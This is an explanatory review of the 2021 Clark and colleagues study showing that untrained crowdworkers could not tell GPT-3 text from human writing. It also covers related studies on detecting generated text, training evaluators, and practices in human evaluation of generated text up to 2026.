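# Can Untrained Readers Tell GPT-3 Text from Human Writing? The 2021 Study by Clark and Colleagues and What Followed

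## Asking people to judge machine-written text, before 2021

A language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. Since about 2019, the strongest models have produced passages that many readers think a person wrote. Researchers measure how often this happens by mixing machine-written passages with human ones and asking people to sort them. In 2021, six researchers at the University of Washington ran such a test on GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had presented a year earlier. Clark, August and colleagues reported in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) that people given only minimal instructions did no better than chance. This was awkward for text generation researchers, who relied on such people to judge whether their systems were improving.

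It is easy to confuse whether a text can be detected as machine-written with whether a given reader can detect it. Software may find traces that no reader sees, and readers differ a great deal in how well they detect such text. Knowing either answer doesn't tell us whether that reader can judge how good the text is.

### What a language model does with a prompt

GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) are base models, which OpenAI trained only to continue text. The user supplies an opening, called the prompt. The model computes the probability that each of roughly 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) comes next. A separate rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. After "two cups of", the token "flour" gets a high probability and "gravel" a very low one, though not zero.

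A base model has not been trained to follow requests, so the prompt has to look like the start of the desired document. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI describe how GPT-3, given the first sentence of a news story, often treated it as a tweet and wrote replies. To get news articles instead, they put three complete ones into the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a fourth, which GPT-3 then wrote. This method, called few-shot prompting, does not change the model; the examples only make a news article the most likely continuation.

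### Why researchers asked people, and which people

Software can score a generated text by counting the words it shares with a human-written reference. Such scores are cheap, and van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, found them in 80% of the papers they surveyed from two 2018 conferences. They noted that the scores penalize correct but unexpected wording and repeatedly fail to match people's judgments of the same texts. They still called human evaluation, in which people judge the output, the gold standard for assessing a system overall. The most informative kind tests whether the system helps people in its real use, but that takes time and money, and only 3% of the papers did it. The rest showed people the text on its own and asked for a rating.

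Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers and found 204 names for the qualities that people had rated, which they reduced to 71 distinct qualities. In 279 of 478 cases, the paper gave no definition. Humanlikeness, meaning how believable a text is as the work of a person, was appealing because an evaluator's judgment of who wrote a text can be checked against a right answer. Brown and colleagues added that training pushes a language model to match the text that people write, so people's failure to tell the two apart is a potential measure of success. They noted in a footnote that accuracy might fall below 50% if a model's articles were consistently more impressive than human ones, which suggests that the most humanlike text isn't always the best.

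The evaluators were often crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, held that many rating tasks require only a command of the language, and that a wide population is an advantage when judging fluency. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) traces the practice to claims from 2008 that a small number of crowdworkers could replace one expert. Van der Lee and colleagues found a median of four evaluators per study, while most experimental designs call for a hundred or more, and crowdsourcing was the practical way to recruit that many. They also worried that experts bring their own opinions and biases, which ordinary readers may not share.

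### The detection task and its measures

In the usual set-up, half of the texts are human-written and half are machine-written. The evaluator reads one and picks from four answers: definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine, or definitely machine. For scoring, the researchers combine these into two categories, human and machine, so random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50%.

Accuracy alone hides a lot. Someone who answers "human" every time also scores 50%, without having caught a single machine text. Two further numbers expose this. Recall is the share of machine-written texts that the evaluator correctly calls machine-written, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that the evaluator wrongly calls machine-written. With a balanced set,

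accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

In *Judge the Judges*, a large study of product reviews, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) had 900 Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 3,600 reviews were real or machine-written. Half were real, and half came from twelve generators that predate 2018. Individual accuracy was 66.6%, but workers caught only 54% of the machine-written reviews and mistook 21% of the real ones for fakes. They usually took reviews to be real, so they were more accurate on real reviews than on fake ones.

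The last measure is how much evaluators agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading because two people who each answer "human" at random two-thirds of the time will give the same answer on 56% of texts. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 0 means that evaluators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means that they always agree. An alpha near 0 in a detection study is a problem even for readers who aren't interested in detection, because it suggests that the answers depend on who was asked.

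### GPT-2: crowdworkers fail, students do better

The most instructive early study, *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), compared how two groups of people and a piece of software judged the same excerpts. It used 150 excerpts written by GPT-2 Large, a version with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and 150 human-written ones from the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 had learned from. Evaluators first saw 16 tokens and chose one of the four answers. They answered again each time more of the text appeared, up to 192 tokens, which is a paragraph or two.

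Even on the full 192 tokens, the crowdworkers' accuracy was around 50%, and over 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human". The researchers then gave the same task to 22 university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students were 71.4% accurate on the longest excerpts.

The crowdworkers were sometimes careless, but not often enough to explain why they scored 50% when the students scored 71%. One question in ten was a trap whose text stated which answer to pick, and the crowdworkers got 83% of these right, compared with 92% for the students. The ten worked examples the students had seen may explain the gap, but the students also differed from the crowdworkers in education and probably in motivation, and the design can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of these differences.

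Ippolito and colleagues also note that their best students scored 85% or higher, and take this as a sign that people can do very well at the task. These scores call for some caution because every student above 85% had judged 14 excerpts or fewer. Among those who judged more, the best score was 84.6%, on 40 excerpts, which is still impressive. Randomly chosen pairs of students agreed on only 59% of excerpts. Two readers who were each right 71% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree about that often, so no common set of texts fooled everybody.

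When the students correctly identified a machine text, it was often because the topic drifted or a statement was plainly false. One excerpt described Atlanta as an information hub of the nation's capital. Their mistakes about human texts often came from leftover web page formatting.

### Why the text that fooled people was easy for software

The machine excerpts came in three kinds, each produced with a different rule for picking the next token. The simplest rule samples from the whole distribution, so any token can be picked, in proportion to its probability. Thousands of tokens are each very unlikely, but their combined probability is large enough that a few will turn up over a couple of hundred tokens, and an odd word can derail the sentences that follow. Nucleus sampling excludes these unlikely tokens, in this study by keeping only the most likely tokens up to 96% of the total probability.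 Top-k sampling is stricter in most contexts and keeps a fixed number of tokens, here the 40 most likely, however the probability is spread.

To compare the students with an automatic detector, Ippolito and colleagues further trained BERT, a Google language model, to label excerpts as human-written or machine-written. Accuracy on the 192-token excerpts was as follows.

| Rule for choosing the next token | Students | BERT detector |
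|---|---|---|
| Top-k (the 40 likeliest) | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus (the likeliest, up to 96% of the probability) | 77% | 81% |
| No restriction | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for people and the easiest for the software, and the same property explains both. With only safe words on offer, the model rarely produces the jarring phrase or contradiction that a reader notices. But human writers use unusual words all the time, and top-k text has too few of them. At the first word the model generated, 80% of top-k choices fell among the 500 commonest tokens, whereas human text needed at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share. Nobody counts word frequencies while reading, and a trained classifier can pick them up easily. (The order of the lower two rows in the students' column means little, as each rests on fewer than 90 student judgements of machine text.)

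So text can fool most readers and still be easy for software to detect. But a detector trained only on top-k text fell below 50% accuracy on unrestricted samples.

Software can also help people spot machine-written text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured each word by the probability a language model assigned it, and with this aid 35 students in a language-processing class improved their accuracy from 54% to 72%. Three in five of their texts were machine-written, so answering "machine" every time would have scored 60%, more than the students managed unaided. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the colours would keep helping as generators lost their statistical quirks.

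### GPT-3: close to chance on news

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, and its makers were the first to test whether people could tell its text from human writing. Brown and colleagues took 25 titles and subtitles from the news site newser.com and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. They recruited 718 people in the United States from a vetted pool of Mechanical Turk workers, around 80 for each model, and kept 621 after a screening question. Each person got a quiz of 25 articles, about half of them human. Each title appeared with its real article in one version of the quiz and with the machine's article in the other. The study added a fifth possible answer, "I don't know", which did not count towards accuracy.

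Another group read deliberately bad articles, written by a small model with no example articles in its prompt and extra randomness in its word choice. This group is the most useful part of the design because its score of 86% shows that people from this pool understood the task and were paying attention.

With the real models, accuracy fell as size grew, from 76% for the smallest, with 125 million parameters, to 52% for the full GPT-3, with 175 billion (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). For the six models in between, in order of size, it was 61, 68, 62, 62, 60 and 55%. The decline was clear but not steady, since accuracy was higher for the third-smallest model than for the second. Participants also spent more time per article as the models grew. Their accuracy was 12% on a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 61% on the GPT-3 article they found easiest to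 identify.

Longer texts did not make GPT-3 easier to detect, although the students judging GPT-2 had improved with every extension of the excerpt. Brown and colleagues tested people on twelve Reuters stories and machine versions averaging about 500 words. Accuracy was 88% on deliberately bad articles and again 52% on GPT-3's. The researchers name factual errors as a sign of machine writing, because the model had no access to the events behind a headline. But participants were told not to look anything up, so only those who already knew the story could use that clue.

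### What nobody had tested by early 2021

In November 2020, *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020), a survey of automatic detectors, stated without qualification that people spot machine-written news, product reviews and comments only at chance level. That claim seems too general, because the students' 71% accuracy on GPT-2 text suggested that the result depends on who is reading. The evidence on GPT-3 was thinner. The 52% accuracy came only from news articles, and nobody knew whether readers would do as badly on fiction, which is less constrained, or on instructions, which have to work.

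It was also unclear what people were looking at when they judged GPT-3's text. Gârbacea and colleagues list the reasons crowdworkers gave for calling a product review fake, which included bad grammar, odd wording, repeated phrases, contradictions, and writing that seemed too formal, too vague or short on emotion. Bad grammar may have been a fair clue with the generators of 2017, but GPT-3 wrote fluent English, so readers who still looked for grammatical mistakes would be looking for the wrong thing.

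The most practical open question was whether training would help crowdworkers. The students had scored much better after ten examples and a group discussion, but no one had given crowdworkers the same preparation or tested any preparation on GPT-3 text. If a few minutes of training could bring crowdworkers close to the students' score, researchers could keep their cheap, quick evaluations and just add a page of instructions at the start.

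## The 2021 experiments: untrained evaluators and three short trainings

Clark and colleagues ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, people given minimal instructions tried to tell human texts from texts by GPT-2 or GPT-3. In the second, different people did the GPT-3 task after one of three short trainings. Clark and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in August 2021, where it won an Outstanding Paper award.

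### Making the texts

The study used stories, local news and recipes. For each type, the researchers collected 50 human texts and generated 50 with the full GPT-3 and 50 with GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

The human stories came from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. The researchers found 255 that began "Once upon a time", picked 50 at random, and gave the models the same opening. For news, they gathered 2,111 recent articles from 15 local newspapers and removed those that weren't local or that mentioned the pandemic. Fifty of the remaining articles served as human texts, and the models got the headline and first sentence of 50 others. Using recent local news made it harder for a model to copy an article from its training data. For recipes, the models got a title and a list of ingredients. This left them the least freedom, because the text had to use those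 ingredients to make that dish.

Each prompt also contained three complete human texts of the same kind, as in Brown and colleagues' news experiment. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-3's default setting. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1, so at 0.7 a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely. GPT-3's texts therefore contained fewer unlikely tokens than its raw probabilities would have produced, which probably made them harder for readers to detect, as stricter sampling had done with GPT-2.

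All texts had at least 100 words, and the researchers cut each one at the first sentence ending after the 100th word. They also replaced eleven generated stories that largely copied one of the examples in the prompt. Some flaws remained. The models would start a new headline before finishing the article, especially in news.

### The task and the people

The first experiment had 780 evaluators in the United States, 130 for each combination of model and kind of text. Each judged five texts on the usual four-point scale. People who chose "definitely human" then had to say why, and everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human.

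The researchers paid each evaluator $1.25. They aimed for about $10 an hour, so they expected the task to take seven and a half minutes, or a minute and a half to read, rate and comment on each text.

Evaluators needed more than 1,000 completed tasks on the platform and an acceptance rate above 95%. The researchers also rejected anyone whose explanations were copied from the text, didn't match the rating, ignored the instructions or were too short or vague to interpret. This removed 445 people across both experiments, or 18.6% of the participants. The filter is fairly strict, but someone could still pass it by skimming a text and writing a plausible explanation.

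### Results without training

Evaluators were right 57.9% of the time when the machine texts came from GPT-2, which is clearly better than chance, and 49.9% of the time when they came from GPT-3, which is indistinguishable from chance. The GPT-3 figure is based on 1,950 judgments, so its margin of error is about two percentage points either way. This rules out any substantial average ability to tell GPT-3 text from human writing, but not a very slight one.

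| Texts | Accuracy | Recall | Answered "human" | Answered "definitely" | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 stories | 62% | 56% | 55% | 52% | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 news | 57% | 47% | 60% | 51% | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 recipes | 55% | 40% | 65% | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 stories | 48% | 36% | 62% | 48% | 0.03 |
| GPT-3 news | 51% | 37% | 66% | 52% | 0.05 |
| GPT-3 recipes | 50% | 34% | 66% | 51% | 0.00 |

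The biggest drop was in stories, from 62% to 48%. Both groups read from the same set of human stories, so the difference must come from the machine-written ones.

In the GPT-3 story test, evaluators called 36% of the machine stories machine-written. They gave that answer for about 38% of all stories, and since half the stories were human, they must have given it for about 40% of the human ones. Their accuracy was therefore about (0.36 + 1 − 0.40) / 2 = 0.48, close to chance. Evaluators leaned towards answering "human" and were slightly more suspicious of the human stories than of GPT-3's. In the GPT-2 test, the same calculation shows that they called 56% of the machine stories and about 34% of the human ones machine-written, so they were about 22 percentage points more likely to suspect a machine story than a human one.

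Evaluators' tendency to answer "human" explains the low recall but not the low accuracy. If they had only been too trusting, they would still have called GPT-3's stories machine-written more often than the human ones. Telling them to be more suspicious would have made them catch more machine stories but also mislabel more human ones, with no gain in accuracy.

Agreement between evaluators, measured by alpha, was close to chance, so they had no shared method. If they had all relied on the same useless clue, they could still have scored 50%, but alpha would have been high. They also did not seem to notice that the task had become harder, as they answered "definitely" about half the time with either model.

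### The reasons evaluators gave

To find out what people based their judgments on, two of the researchers read 150 random comments from the GPT-3 groups, one per person, and labelled the reasons in each. Of the labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, style or level of detail, and 25% concerned content, such as whether the text was accurate, consistent or sensible. The other 28% were about what machines can and can't do. Forty-five of the 150 comments mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation, where GPT-3 rarely made mistakes.

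The reasons also contradicted each other. Evaluators cited formality, clarity and grammatical mistakes as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. One comment reads, "Lack of oxford comma. A computer would know better." Another reads, "The writer used proper grammar and punctuation. No bot could write this". People will take polish as a human trait if they think machines write badly, and mistakes as a human trait if they think machines never make them. Both beliefs favour the answer "human", which may be part of why that answer was so common.

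Other evaluators took signs of feeling or experience as evidence of a human author. One thought a person had written a text because it mentioned love. Another saw human uncertainty in a recipe's instruction to marinate the apples for "about" 30 minutes. But GPT-3 was trained on many recipes and love stories, so it could reproduce such language without any feeling or experience.

The paper's main example is a GPT-3 story about a good, noble and honest pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than out at sea. One evaluator took that wish as proof of a human author, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand it. Others decided that a machine had written the story, sometimes citing the same features. A better clue is that the pirate would first rather chase sharks away from his ship than sail to foreign ports, but two sentences later would rather not be on a ship at all. That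 is still weak evidence, because people who post stories on Reddit also lose track of their characters.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. Asking people what they would change invites comments on things that are easy to change, such as commas rather than plot. Evaluators may also have decided first and looked for a reason afterwards. The contradictions are harder to dismiss, and they are consistent with the near-zero agreement.

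### Three short trainings

The second experiment tested whether a few minutes of preparation would help. The researchers recruited 1,170 new evaluators, 130 for each combination of training and kind of text, and gave them the same GPT-3 task with the same texts.

Evaluators in the instructions training received a short list of advice to look for repetition and for inaccurate or contradictory statements, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Part of this advice came from a pilot with 22 crowdworkers and 11 graduate students in language processing, in which the most accurate evaluators paid attention to things like repetition. The crowdworkers in the pilot mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students did.

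In the examples training, evaluators did three practice rounds. In each, they read a text, guessed its source, and then saw the right answer with a short explanation. One practice story was about a man in "a place that was not a place at all", who sits in silence, thinks, and doesn't know what to think. According to the explanation, the story repeats itself and doesn't seem to go anywhere.

For the comparison training, the researchers paired each of those practice texts with one from the other source that had the same opening, and the evaluator had to pick the machine-written one. The test afterward still showed one text at a time.

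The researchers were unable to carry out a fourth training, in which people would rewrite generated text to make it more human. Fewer than 30% of the recruits stayed with the task, and the researchers had to reject more than half of the submitted work.

| Training | Pay | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes | Answered "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
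| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the examples training beat no training by a statistically significant margin. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.25, meaning the average score rose by a quarter of the typical spread between individual scores, or about one more correct answer for every 18 texts.

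The gain from examples was 8.6 points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, none of them significant. The examples may still have helped, because the researchers made many comparisons and so set a strict threshold for each (p < 0.0033 instead of the usual 0.05). With 130 people per group, a real gain of several points could easily miss it. In the abstract of *Text Generation and Evaluation for Human-Machine Collaborative Writing*, a dissertation that includes the study, Clark (2021) says that no training significantly improved performance. This is too strong, since the overall gain from examples was significant. In the paper, the researchers claim that no training helped consistently across the three kinds of text.

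For stories, evaluators seem to have become better at telling machine text from human text. Recall rose from 36% to 53%, while the share of human stories that they called machine-written stayed at about 40%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines can't be creative. For news, recall rose by 8 points, but evaluators also called more human articles machine-written, which cancelled much of the gain.

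Comments about content rose from 25% to 50% of the labels, and comments about form fell from 47% to 33%. It's hard to know how much this reflects a change in how people read, because the evaluators had just seen examples of good reasons in the practice rounds, and some may have repeated them.

I would be more worried about the last column of the table.

The examples training raised accuracy by 5 points and the share of "definitely" answers by 14 points, so people's confidence grew more than their accuracy. Agreement between evaluators stayed low, with the highest alpha, 0.11, among those who had read the instructions and judged stories. Their accuracy was exactly 50%.

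### How far the result reaches

Some features of the design made the task harder than necessary. A text of little more than 100 words leaves little room for contradictions or digressions, and Ippolito and colleagues had found that people detect GPT-2 text better in longer excerpts (though longer news articles had not helped with GPT-3). The evaluators also practiced on only three texts, while the students judging GPT-2 had worked through ten. So the second experiment shows that a training short enough for Mechanical Turk achieves little, but it does not show what a longer one could do.

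The human-written stories came from Reddit and nobody had filtered them for quality, so GPT-3 only had to match forum posts, not published fiction. But this can't be the main reason evaluators performed at chance, since they were no more accurate on news and recipes.

It is unclear how much of the failure was due to the texts and how much to the readers' effort. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers rate stories from the same Reddit collection alongside stories by a GPT-2 model. The crowdworkers had passed similar filters. When they saw one story at a time, they gave human and machine stories similar scores, while the teachers told them apart. About 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. Results also varied from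 day to day. When different workers rated the same human stories on three days, agreement on grammar among each day's workers was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18.

These ratings measured the quality of a weaker model's text, so they don't show that teachers would have caught GPT-3. But they make it likely that some of the evaluators in the 2021 study were hardly reading. Brown and colleagues had checked for this by including deliberately bad articles, but Clark and colleagues did not. The closest they had was the GPT-2 condition, where 58% accuracy shows that at least some people were paying attention. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, a follow-up that shares an author with the 2021 study, Dou, Forbes and colleagues suitably limit the finding to "conventional crowdsourcing", which they say can no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's.

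The study also can't show whether some individuals were good at the task. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five texts right, so about 12 of the 390 untrained GPT-3 evaluators should have had a perfect score by luck. A reader who is right 90% of the time would get a perfect score only 59% of the time. If one evaluator in twenty had been that good and the rest had guessed, the average would have been 52%, which is within the margin of error.

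Finally, the result is for a base model, and training a model to follow instructions seems to affect its style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared their continuations with the real ones. The base models, including OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the replacement for the original GPT-3, stayed closer to the human style than instruction-trained models did. A reader who can't spot GPT-3 might therefore still learn to recognize a chat model, and the 49.9% figure doesn't apply to chat models. Outside researchers can no longer repeat the experiment with new GPT-3 texts, because OpenAI withdrew the original model from its API on January 4, 2024, as it had announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*.

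## What the result changed in the human evaluation of generated text

Clark and colleagues drew a conclusion about quality ratings as well as detection. Researchers mostly used crowdworkers to rate how good a text was, not to guess who wrote it. By 2021, the strongest models' errors were often in the content, such as false statements or contradictions, which readers have to pay attention to notice. But the study's evaluators mostly commented on grammar and style, and Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which rewards speed. If people read the same way when they rate quality, they will give high ratings to fluent text that makes no sense.

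Asking for separate ratings of grammar, coherence and other qualities may not solve this. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ratings tended to rise and fall together, possibly because evaluators don't judge each quality separately.

### How far the inference carries

The 2021 experiments don't test this conclusion directly, because the evaluators didn't rate quality. Someone may be unable to tell whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a recipe and still notice that the steps never use the butter. And if GPT-3's stories were as good as the Reddit stories, evaluators would be right to rate them equally. The evaluators' comments are better evidence than the 49.9% accuracy, since they show what people noticed. But many of the comments answered a question about making the text more humanlike, and a question about coherence might have turned people's attention to the content.

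Karpinska and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each human or GPT-2 story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. When the crowdworkers saw one story at a time, they missed a difference in quality that English teachers saw, which supports Clark and colleagues' conclusion. But when they saw the human and machine stories for a prompt side by side, they rated the human ones significantly higher.

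This doesn't conflict with the weak effect of the comparison training in 2021, which used pairs only for practice.

Karpinska and colleagues also found that the usual filters did little to remove careless workers. Clark and colleagues had required an acceptance rate above 95%, but by one estimate about 95% of workers have a rate of at least 98%, because the people who post tasks rarely reject anything. The platform's timing is also misleading because it includes time when a worker has several tasks open. It gave one worker's average as 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22. On one day, excluding workers with a median time under 40 seconds raised the average coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

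Karpinska and colleagues recommend hiring experts whenever possible, but even the teachers found the task hard. They spent longer on the machine stories than on the human ones, and agreed less with each other about the machine stories.

### What Clark and colleagues recommended

Clark and colleagues recommend that researchers who have to use short tasks on Mechanical Turk train evaluators with examples and ask them to explain their judgments. The case for examples is modest, since they raised evaluators' confidence more than their accuracy, but Clark and colleagues hope they will also show evaluators how good machine text can be and how carefully they need to read it. Asking for explanations takes little effort and can reveal that evaluators are judging something other than what the researchers intended.

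Clark and colleagues add that longer projects with qualified, thoroughly trained evaluators may work better. They ask researchers to publish their instructions and training materials, because without them it is hard to tell why two studies disagree.

Clark and colleagues mainly recommend replacing ratings of isolated texts with tasks that give people a reason to care about the content. One of their examples is *TuringAdvice* (2020), in which a model gives advice on 200 recent situations that people had described on Reddit. For each situation, three crowdworkers who have passed a qualification exam see the model's advice next to a person's, and the majority decides which is more helpful. Clark and colleagues also mention tasks in which people write stories with a model's help or play a game to find where machine text begins.

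Clark and colleagues did not test whether any of these tasks would catch errors that their evaluators had missed. Usefulness may also be hard for crowdworkers to judge. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2020 study that found this very difficult and suggested using experts. Picking the advice that looks more helpful is also a weaker test than following it and seeing what happens.

### Marking errors instead of guessing the author

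Dou and colleagues still used crowdworkers but gave them a different task. In their scheme, called Scarecrow, workers read a news paragraph without knowing who or what wrote it, then highlight each problem, assign it to one of ten types and explain it. Eight types are errors, including redundancy, self-contradiction, bad arithmetic and violations of common sense. The other two cover technical jargon and claims that the reader would have to look up.

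Dou and colleagues prepared their workers much more thoroughly than Clark and colleagues had in 2021. They paid each worker $40 to take a long training and test, and only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could continue. They then paid $3.50 per paragraph, compared with 25 cents per text in the 2021 study. Ten workers read each of about 1,300 paragraphs, and workers marked more than 41,000 passages in all.

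With the same sampling settings for every model, workers found more errors in GPT-3's paragraphs than in human ones. GPT-3 made fewer factual and common-sense errors than the GPT-2 models but did not clearly improve on their grammar or arithmetic. The number of errors depended heavily on the settings. When GPT-3 always picked the most likely token, its text had more errors than that of the largest GPT-2. When Dou and colleagues kept this rule but added a penalty for repeating words, GPT-3's text had as few marked errors as human writing. Clark and colleagues had tested only one setting, so their result might have been different with another.

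Scarecrow shows that crowdworkers can find errors in GPT-3's text if they have enough training and a specific task. It doesn't show that they could tell a GPT-3 paragraph from a human one, because human paragraphs contain errors too.

A single reader also misses many errors. Dou and colleagues compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine. On average, a worker had marked only 9% of the words that the others had marked as self-contradiction, and 35% of those they had marked as redundant. Some of this gap is disagreement about what counts as an error, but in pilot studies most of the problems that workers marked were real. If trained people working slowly overlook this much, it is not surprising that untrained people missed the contradiction in the pirate story.

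### When people rated GPT-3 above human writers

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that the usual way of averaging ratings is itself a problem. Ninety crowdworkers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, one story by each of five anonymous writers: a human source and GPT-3 models of four sizes. The human stories scored 0.39 points lower than those of the largest GPT-3, a difference significant only at the lenient 10% level. Dugan and colleagues, whose study comes next, cite this as evidence that people found GPT-3's text more humanlike than human text, but the crowdworkers rated the stories' quality, not how humanlike they seemed.

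Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think the result is probably wrong, and blame the rating scale. Suppose a reader values each story somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds up to a whole number. If every story by writer X is worth 3.0, X's average rating is 3. If half of Y's stories are worth 3.1 and half 2.1, their true average is only 2.6, but they are rated 4 and 3, which average 3.5, so Y is rated higher although the reader prefers X. Averaging over several readers adds another problem, because those who use the whole scale influence the average more than those who only give 3s and 4s.

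As an alternative to ordinary ratings, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky have people read several texts by each writer and estimate the probability that one writer is better than the other. They then average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. With this method, crowdworkers favored each GPT-3 model over the next smaller one, with average estimates of 69%, 63% and 58%. The crowdworkers put the chance that the human source was better than the largest GPT-3 at 54%, not significantly different from 50%. Ordinary ratings produced only two of the five results that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had expected.

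The criticism of averaging is sound, but the experiment supports the alternative less strongly than it appears to. People gave their probabilities after reading five stories by each writer, while each rating was for a single story. Also, every question about two GPT-3 models asked for the chance that the larger one was better, so a habit of answering above 50% would have produced the expected order.

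The human writers' low score may not have been a mistake. People can prefer one text to another even when they can't identify which one a person wrote. The 2021 study found that people couldn't tell GPT-3's text from human text, but that was not enough reason for Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to expect a tie. The largest model they tested was also probably a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and its stories may have been better than the human stories from Reddit.

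### Finding where the machine text begins

Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) turned the game that Clark and colleagues recommended into a large study, *Real or Fake Text?*, with students recruited from two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. Players see a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A human always wrote the first sentence, and in most passages a model wrote everything after a certain point. Players have to stop at the first machine-written sentence. A correct answer scores five points, a late answer loses one point for each sentence of delay, and stopping too early scores nothing.

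After removing players who had exploited the scoring, the researchers had 21,646 answers. Players found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points for guessing. Some of the missing points had little to do with how good the models were, since players averaged only 2.75 in control rounds where the passage switched to a completely unrelated news article.

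Skill varied widely between players, which the 2021 study could not have shown. The best tenth also agreed more often, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.25 for all players. Players in one section of the course got a detailed guide to spotting machine text and extra credit based on their scores, and they improved with practice. Those in the other section got basic instructions and a fixed reward, and did not improve. Because the guide and the reward changed together, their effects can't be separated.

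Players also gave reasons for their choices. Those who cited common sense, irrelevance or a contradiction averaged about 2.5 points, while those who cited grammar averaged 1.8, the lowest of any reason. These scores fit the advice in the 2021 instructions training, although that advice had hardly helped anyone.

These results are for GPT-2 and a model of similar size. In a smaller second round, scores on GPT-3's text did not differ significantly from scores on GPT-2's. Dugan and colleagues suspect that showing one sentence at a time hides differences between strong models. If so, the game is useful for studying readers but is not a good way to measure progress in text generation, which is what Clark and colleagues wanted it for.

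None of these four studies repeated the 2021 experiment. Their participants answered questions about quality, errors or the point where the author changes, so the results bear on what Clark and colleagues concluded about human evaluation but do not check the 49.9% accuracy figure.

### Human evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have only partly adopted the recommendations. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used people to judge longer generated texts, all from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. They gave a paper credit for a point if it included any information on it.

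| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Instructions or guidelines for the evaluators | 52% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 46% |
| Where the evaluators came from, such as a crowdsourcing platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any step to ensure quality, such as training or a pilot study | 22% |
| Removal of poor-quality answers | 6% |

About half of the papers follow the advice to publish instructions, and at most about a fifth mention training, though some researchers may train their evaluators without saying so. Mei and colleagues did not record whether researchers asked evaluators for reasons, and they give no figure for tests of usefulness.

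Reporting may have improved a little. In Karpinska and colleagues' survey of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020, only ten (22%) mentioned pay. But those papers all used Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is rough.

The evaluators seem to have changed more. Of the papers that described their evaluators, half used people they called experts and 31% used students. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* noted in 2022 that some researchers were leaving crowdsourcing platforms as generated text improved. The groups are still small, with a median of three evaluators, although Scarecrow had needed ten trained workers per paragraph because each one missed so many errors.

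Researchers also now ask human evaluators more about content. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the methods of 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that in papers on summarization, people now rate fluency less often, and factual accuracy and missing information more often. Clark and colleagues would have wanted this change, but their study may have had little to do with it, since fluency ratings no longer separate models once nearly all of them write fluently.

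The biggest change, which the 2021 recommendations did not anticipate, is that many researchers now have a language model rate the text. Yang and colleagues found such model judges in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. After allowing for year, task and conference, papers that use model judges are 28% more likely to include human evaluation too, so the models have not simply replaced people. At ACL, one of the main conferences in the field, the share of papers on longer texts that included human evaluation fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, but the number of such papers rose from 192 to 351, by Mei and colleagues' counts.

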